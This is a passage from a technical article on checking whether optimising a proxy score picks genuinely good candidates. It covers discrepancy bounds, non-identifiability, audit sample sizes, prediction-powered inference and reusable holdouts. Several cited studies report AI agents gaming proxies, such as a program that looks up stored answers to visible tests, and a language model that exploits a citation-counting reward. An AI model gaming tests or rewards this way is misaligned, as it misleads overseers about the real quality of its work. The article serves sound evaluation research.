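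Optimising against a check can make it less reliable. For example, Rosenfeld and Garg's bound held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make source and target features look alike. They had expected this, because such training makes it harder for any critic to treat the two populations differently, whatever the true labels are.

Searching for the worst critic also means optimising a proxy. Researchers can't train a network directly on a count of disagreements, because the count doesn't change smoothly, so they minimise a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025) that with more than two classes, minimising the existing losses perfectly on unlimited data can still miss the largest disagreement. The bound then looks tighter than it should and may be false.

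For example, suppose there are three classes, and one type of input is 0.8 times as common in the source as in the target. A critic that disagrees with the classifier on this type of input gains more on the target than it loses on the source, so the worst critic disagrees. But Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is lowest when the critic gives the classifier's answer a probability of 35% and each alternative slightly less, so the critic that minimises this loss agrees with the classifier.

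Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss depends only on the probability the critic gives the classifier's answer. In tests on 130 combinations of shift and model, it found the larger disagreement almost 80% of the time. They also give a proof that it always leads to the largest disagreement in the limit, but the same example appears to contradict this. The new loss is lowest when the classifier's answer has a probability of 44%. If the critic splits the rest evenly between the two alternatives, each has 28%, and the critic still agrees with the classifier. In their experiments, the bounds from both losses failed more often than they should at the strictest confidence levels.

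### Two worlds with the same data

No check that uses only the observed data can be conclusive, because different worlds can produce the same data. Suppose doctors gave a drug to half of their patients, and 60% of those who received it recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't. The hospital must choose between treating everyone and treating no one. Both worlds in the table fit the records exactly.

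| Recovery rate | Observed? | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients, with the drug | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Treated patients, had they not received it | No | 40% | 80% |
| Untreated patients, without the drug | Yes | 40% | 40% |
| Untreated patients, had they received it | No | 60% | 20% |
| Everyone, if the hospital treats all | No | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone, if the hospital treats none | No | 40% | 60% |

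In World 1, the drug raises everybody's chance of recovery by 20 points. In World 2, it lowers everybody's chance by 20 points, but the doctors gave it to the patients with the best prospects. Giving the drug is therefore the right decision in World 1 and the wrong one in World 2.

A check uses only the observed data, and both worlds produce the same data, so the probability $p$ that its output is "treat everyone" is the same in both. The check is therefore right with probability $p$ in World 1 and $1 - p$ in World 2, and it can't be right more than half of the time in both. This applies to every check above and to any combination of them. More records of the same kind would only make the estimates of the 60% and the 40% more precise.

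Missing labels cause the same difficulty, and both worlds can be realistic. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and half the patients at the first hospital are ill. At a second hospital, 78% of patients test positive. If the test works as before and only the share of ill patients has changed, 80% of them are ill and the test is wrong for 14%. If instead patients with a given test result are as likely to be ill as before, the test is wrong for 22%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, because the same unlabelled data can fit different error rates, no method of estimating accuracy without target labels works for every kind of shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example in which labelled source data and unlabelled target data aren't enough to determine which of two features to classify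 by.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* shows that a rule can give reliable lists of plausible labels in both worlds only if its lists are needlessly long in one of them.

An assumption or a fact from outside the records can rule out one of the worlds. If the hospital knew that the doctors had assigned the drug by coin toss, World 2 would be impossible. The hospital could also give the drug to twenty of the patients whom the doctors would have left untreated. About twelve would recover in World 1 and about four in World 2.

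## Checks that use known or purchased ground truth

Treating those twenty patients would help because it would add outcomes that the records lack. A team can also get true outcomes by simulating a problem whose answer it has chosen, by using a similar problem that somebody has already labelled, or by paying to find the true outcomes for a sample of real cases. The first two usually cost less, so a team can use them before the search begins and save the purchased outcomes for the few candidates left at the end.

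### Planting the answer

To test a search on a simulation, the tester has to run the whole search, with the same number of trials and stopping rule as in the real problem. Scoring a few typical candidates isn't enough, because the search may find atypical ones. At each step, the tester plots the true error and the proxy error of the leading candidate. If the proxy error keeps falling after the true error has started to rise, the search should stop earlier.

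Three numbers help with reading the plot: the rank correlation over all candidates, the rank correlation among those with the best scores, and the regret. Suppose the proxy correctly ranks 95 candidates with true errors of 1 to 95. The search then finds five more that exploit a flaw in the proxy. Their true errors are 96 to 100, but the proxy gives them the five best scores and ranks them correctly relative to each other.

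| | First 95 candidates | All 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all candidates | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Rank correlation, ten best scores | 1.00 | −0.52 |
| Regret | 0 | 95 |

The overall correlation stays high because it reflects all 4,950 pairs of candidates, and the proxy still orders 90% of them correctly. The regret depends on which candidate is selected, so a low correlation among the top candidates causes little regret if their true errors are nearly equal.

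*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test AI agents that write software. Each of its 30 tasks has two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which checks one feature at a time, and the search uses the share of these tests passed as its score. The second set is hidden and checks the same features in combination. A reference program passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible.

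In one run, the search found a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But it selected a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and that passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The lookup program's proxy error was 44 points lower, but its proxy gap was 87 points larger (97 against 10). By the regret identity, choosing it raised the true error by 43 points.

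Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Searching for longer did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden pass rates, and the largest gaps often grew. Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task. The hidden tests are also finite, so a program with no gap may still have faults.

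### When the simulator shares the proxy's assumptions

A simulation can't expose a fault that its design rules out. If a team's score assumes unconfoundedness and the simulated doctors decide only on recorded characteristics, the score will look sound however real doctors behave. If a linear model generates the outcomes and a linear plug-in model scores the candidates, the test has a built-in congeniality bias.

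To avoid this, the tester can break each assumption by increasing amounts until the search picks the wrong candidate. In the two-worlds example, 60% of treated patients recovered, against 40% of untreated ones. Suppose the drug has the same effect on everyone, but the doctors chose to treat patients whose chance of recovery was already $h$ points higher than the others'. The drug's true effect is then $20 - h$ points, so treating everyone becomes the wrong decision once $h$ exceeds 20. The simulation can't show how large $h$ is, but people who know how the doctors chose patients may be able to judge whether 20 points is plausible.

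### Borrowing a problem with labels

A real problem with known answers avoids the simulator's assumptions, but it may differ from the problem at hand. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a selection rule carries over. The researchers trained many small image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on two altered collections, one of corrupted images and one of sequences of perturbed images. The aim was to pick the classifier whose accuracy fell least from its training images to the altered ones.

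They had 36 measures for choosing a classifier without labels for the altered images, such as the loss on the training images. To pick a measure, they looked at true outcomes for nine groups of classifiers under one kind of alteration. They then used the measure that had worked well to choose a classifier from a tenth group under the other kind, and repeated this with each group as the tenth. The table gives the regret as a share of the difference between the worst and best classifier in the group.

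| How they chose the measure | Learned on corruptions, used on perturbations | Learned on perturbations, used on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes under the other alteration | 0.196 | 0.274 |
| Outcomes on clean images | 0.159 | 0.207 |
| Always the training loss | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| No measure: random classifier | 0.377 | 0.421 |

The learned rule was clearly better than a random choice, but no better than a rule learned on clean images. With only ten groups, the differences among the top three rows are well within the uncertainty. A rule learned from outcomes under the target alteration scored 0.211 and 0.249, so the main difficulty may have been the small number of groups rather than the change of alteration.

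This was also an easy test of transfer, because both alterations were forms of Gaussian noise. The result doesn't show whether a rule learned on noisy images would work on, say, blurred ones. And because the target was the drop in accuracy, a classifier that was poor on both kinds of image could count as a good choice.

Transfer also depends on how the candidates differ. For one type of network, many measures did no better than chance at ranking classifiers that differed in learning rate, the step size used in training. They were more reliable when the classifiers differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A borrowed problem should therefore resemble the real one in its candidates as well as its data.

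### How many true outcomes to buy

An audit sample gives the true outcome for a random sample of the cases where the selected classifier or treatment policy will be used. For a classifier, the team pays for diagnoses. For a treatment policy, it has to run a randomised trial, because nobody can observe the outcome of a treatment that a patient did not receive.

To compare two finalists, the team should score both on the same cases and take the difference for each case. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard formula for the number of cases needed:

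$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\Delta^2}$$

$\Delta$ is the difference we want to detect, $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, $\alpha$ is the significance level and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. At 5% significance and 80% power, the $z$ values are 1.960 and 0.842. If $\Delta = 0.03$ and $\sigma_D = 0.3$, the formula gives $7.849 \times 0.09/0.0009 = 784.9$, so the team needs 785 cases. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many cases.

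These figures would fit two classifiers where only the first is right on 6% of cases and only the second is right on 3%. If their error rates are 17% and 20% and the team tests them on separate patients, it needs about 2,626 diagnoses for each classifier. Testing both on the same patients removes the noise from patients whom both get right or both get wrong.

When diagnoses are yes-or-no, the team needs even fewer of them. If two classifiers give the same answer for a patient, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference between their errors is zero. The team therefore needs diagnoses only for the 9% of patients on whom the classifiers disagree, about 70 of the 785. These diagnoses show which classifier is better and by how much, but not how often either is wrong.

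An inconclusive audit can still show that the two finalists probably differ little. With 785 cases, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.021 on either side of the measured difference. If the measured difference is 0.01, the true difference is probably no larger than about 0.03, which may be small enough to accept either finalist.

### Auditing leaders or random candidates

Once a patient has a diagnosis, the team can use it to score every classifier at almost no extra cost. In other searches, each candidate needs its own evaluation, such as making a protein and measuring its brightness, so the team must decide which evaluations to pay for.

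In the example of the 100 candidates, suppose the team can run only ten true evaluations. Ten candidates drawn at random have a 58% chance of including none of the five that exploit the flaw. The ten with the best scores include all five, as well as the five truly best candidates. Evaluating those ten would therefore reveal the flaw and find the best candidate.

Evaluating only the candidates that the proxy ranks highest misses good candidates that it scores poorly, and gives a misleading estimate of the proxy's overall performance. A sensible compromise, similar to the one in the Janus search, is to use most of the evaluations on the top-ranked candidates and a few on random draws from the rest.

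When a team picks the best of ten audited candidates, the winner's audited error tends to be lower than its true error, which is the optimizer's curse on a smaller scale. The team needs to audit the winner on new cases to get an unbiased estimate.

### Combining a few true outcomes with many proxy values

The team may have predictions for thousands of cases but true outcomes for only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference uses both. Let $f$ be the predicted value and $Y$ the true one, with $N$ unaudited cases and $n$ audited ones:

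$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The combined estimate is the average prediction plus the average proxy gap (true error minus predicted error) in the audit sample. Suppose a classifier's predicted error averages 0.12 over 10,000 unaudited patients and 0.14 over 200 audited patients, whose true error averages 0.19. The gap is 0.05, so the combined estimate is 0.17. This is lower than the audit average of 0.19 because the audited patients seem to have been slightly harder to classify than usual.

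*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the predictions by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms. On average the weighted predictions cancel, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the predictions are badly biased. When the predictions are uninformative, $\lambda$ can be set near zero, which gives roughly the plain audit average.

If there are many unaudited cases, good predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between predicted and true values. Chen and colleagues give an exact formula for a limited pool of unaudited cases. With an $R^2$ of 0.5 and 10,000 unaudited cases, the audit of the two finalists would need 408 labels instead of 785.

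When comparing the finalists, the relevant correlation is between the predicted and true *differences* in their errors. A proxy may predict very well which patients are hard to diagnose, and so track both classifiers' errors, yet contain no information about which classifier is right when they disagree.

The method also requires predictions made independently of the audited cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that training the predictor on the same cases makes its errors on them look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) addresses the case where each of many related tasks has only a few labels. For each task, its method uses the other tasks to learn how predictions relate to the truth, then corrects the result with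 the task's own labels.

### Measuring divergence during and after training

A team that has true outcomes throughout a search can track when the proxy diverges from them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with a deliberately poor reward that counted case citations, legal jargon and words. The model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because it stopped giving answers in the required form.

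They tracked two measures. One is the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over the latest 128 answers, where the true reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The other, which they call the regret gap, compares the gains in the two rewards since training began. With $\bar{M}_t$ and $\bar{G}_t$ for the smoothed proxy and true rewards at time $t$,

$$RG_t = (\bar{M}_t - \bar{M}_0) - \alpha\,(\bar{G}_t - \bar{G}_0)$$

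Here $\alpha$ converts true reward into units of proxy reward, and Sahoo and Shenk estimated it from the first tenth of training. At the end of training, the correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097, so about 1.1 units of proxy gain had no matching gain in true reward. The regret gap makes no comparison with the best candidate, so it isn't regret in the sense used above.

The two measures can detect different failures. If every answer's true reward equalled its proxy reward minus an amount that grew slowly during training, the regret gap would rise as quality fell, but the correlation over a short window would stay high. However, the regret gap depends on $\alpha$, which is only meaningful if the two rewards moved together at the start. In this study they probably didn't, because accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while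 the proxy reward was rising.

A third measure, which scored how much an answer looked like a lawyer's work, failed completely. It used the same features as the reward and mostly reflected length. By the end of training, nearly all answers scored close to the maximum, so the measure could no longer separate good answers from bad. The study used a single training run, in which answers grew until they hit the length limit, so the model may have run out of room before giving its verdict.

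Sometimes people learn the truth only when they use the result. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents speed up kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics chips. The agents optimised each kernel's speed in isolation. The researchers then used the kernels in real training runs of three neural networks, and counted a kernel as a failure if it crashed or if an apparent speed-up of more than 2% shrank by over half.

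The initial agent failed in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and network. After an automated search had repeatedly rewritten the agent's code, the final version failed in 32% (12 combinations), compared with 39% (15 combinations) for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. That difference could easily be chance. The study reports how often most of the gain disappeared, but not the average share of the gain that remained.

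The result of such a test also depends on what it times. If a kernel takes up 10% of a training run and becomes twice as fast, the whole run gets only 5% shorter, even though nothing is wrong with the kernel.

### When the audit sample becomes a proxy

An audit sample that a team consults repeatedly becomes part of the search, as reused held-out records do. The results can overstate accuracy much more than ordinary selection would. Suppose the 785 labels in an audit sample are coin tosses, so no classifier can be right more than half of the time on new cases. The team submits 500 classifiers that guess at random, learns each one's accuracy, and reverses the answers of those that score below 50%. The best single classifier will then score about 56% on the audit sample, but a majority vote of all 500 will score about 74%, because each reported accuracy reveals a little about the labels and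 the vote combines that information.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which reusing benchmarks caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Still, the safest policy is to freeze each candidate before collecting a fresh audit sample for it, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires, and to divide the overall significance level among the audits. Dividing 5% among five audits leaves 1% for each, which raises the sample each audit needs from 785 cases to 1,168.

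In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to reuse one held-out sample. The team can access the held-out data only through a program, which compares each candidate's held-out score with its training score. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts that answer against a fixed limit. The team can then ask a very large number of questions, as long as only a few expose overfitting.

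Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, release even less. Their method, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject each round's candidates. For any given history of decisions, the next candidates don't depend on the evaluation data, so an ordinary test of them is valid. The method therefore divides the permitted error $\alpha$ among all the histories that could have occurred. In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ candidates per round, each test may use

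$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

Reusing the cases is safe, but real improvements become steadily less likely to pass. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and one candidate per round, $\delta$ is 0.0125 in the first round and about one in a million in the tenth after two acceptances. On 785 cases, for candidates that differ from the current version on 9% of them, the smallest improvement the method reliably detects rises from about 3.4 percentage points to 5.8.

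Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a language model that revised a classification program over 200 rounds. Every change accepted under REUSE was a real improvement, while up to 20.7% of those accepted under other rules were not. The final accuracy under REUSE was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative, so the false acceptances had done little harm to the final program in this experiment. REUSE mainly gave a reason to trust each accepted change.

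### Accepting, correcting or rejecting the result

1. Before the search, decide how much regret is acceptable and set aside an audit sample or the money for one.
2. Run the whole search on simulated problems, including some that break the proxy's assumptions, and on a similar labelled problem if one exists. If the regret is too large, change the proxy or shorten the search and try again.
3. Run the real search and freeze the leading candidates. Drop any that fail the checks on the observed data.
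4. Get true outcomes for the remaining leaders and for the method currently in use, on the same random cases where possible.
5. Accept the winner if the whole confidence interval shows an improvement over the current method, and if no other audited candidate seems better by more than the acceptable regret.
6. If another leader is clearly better, use the audit results to correct the proxy, search again, and buy a fresh sample for the new winner.
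7. Reject the result and keep the current method if the winner is worse, or if the audit is still inconclusive when the money runs out.
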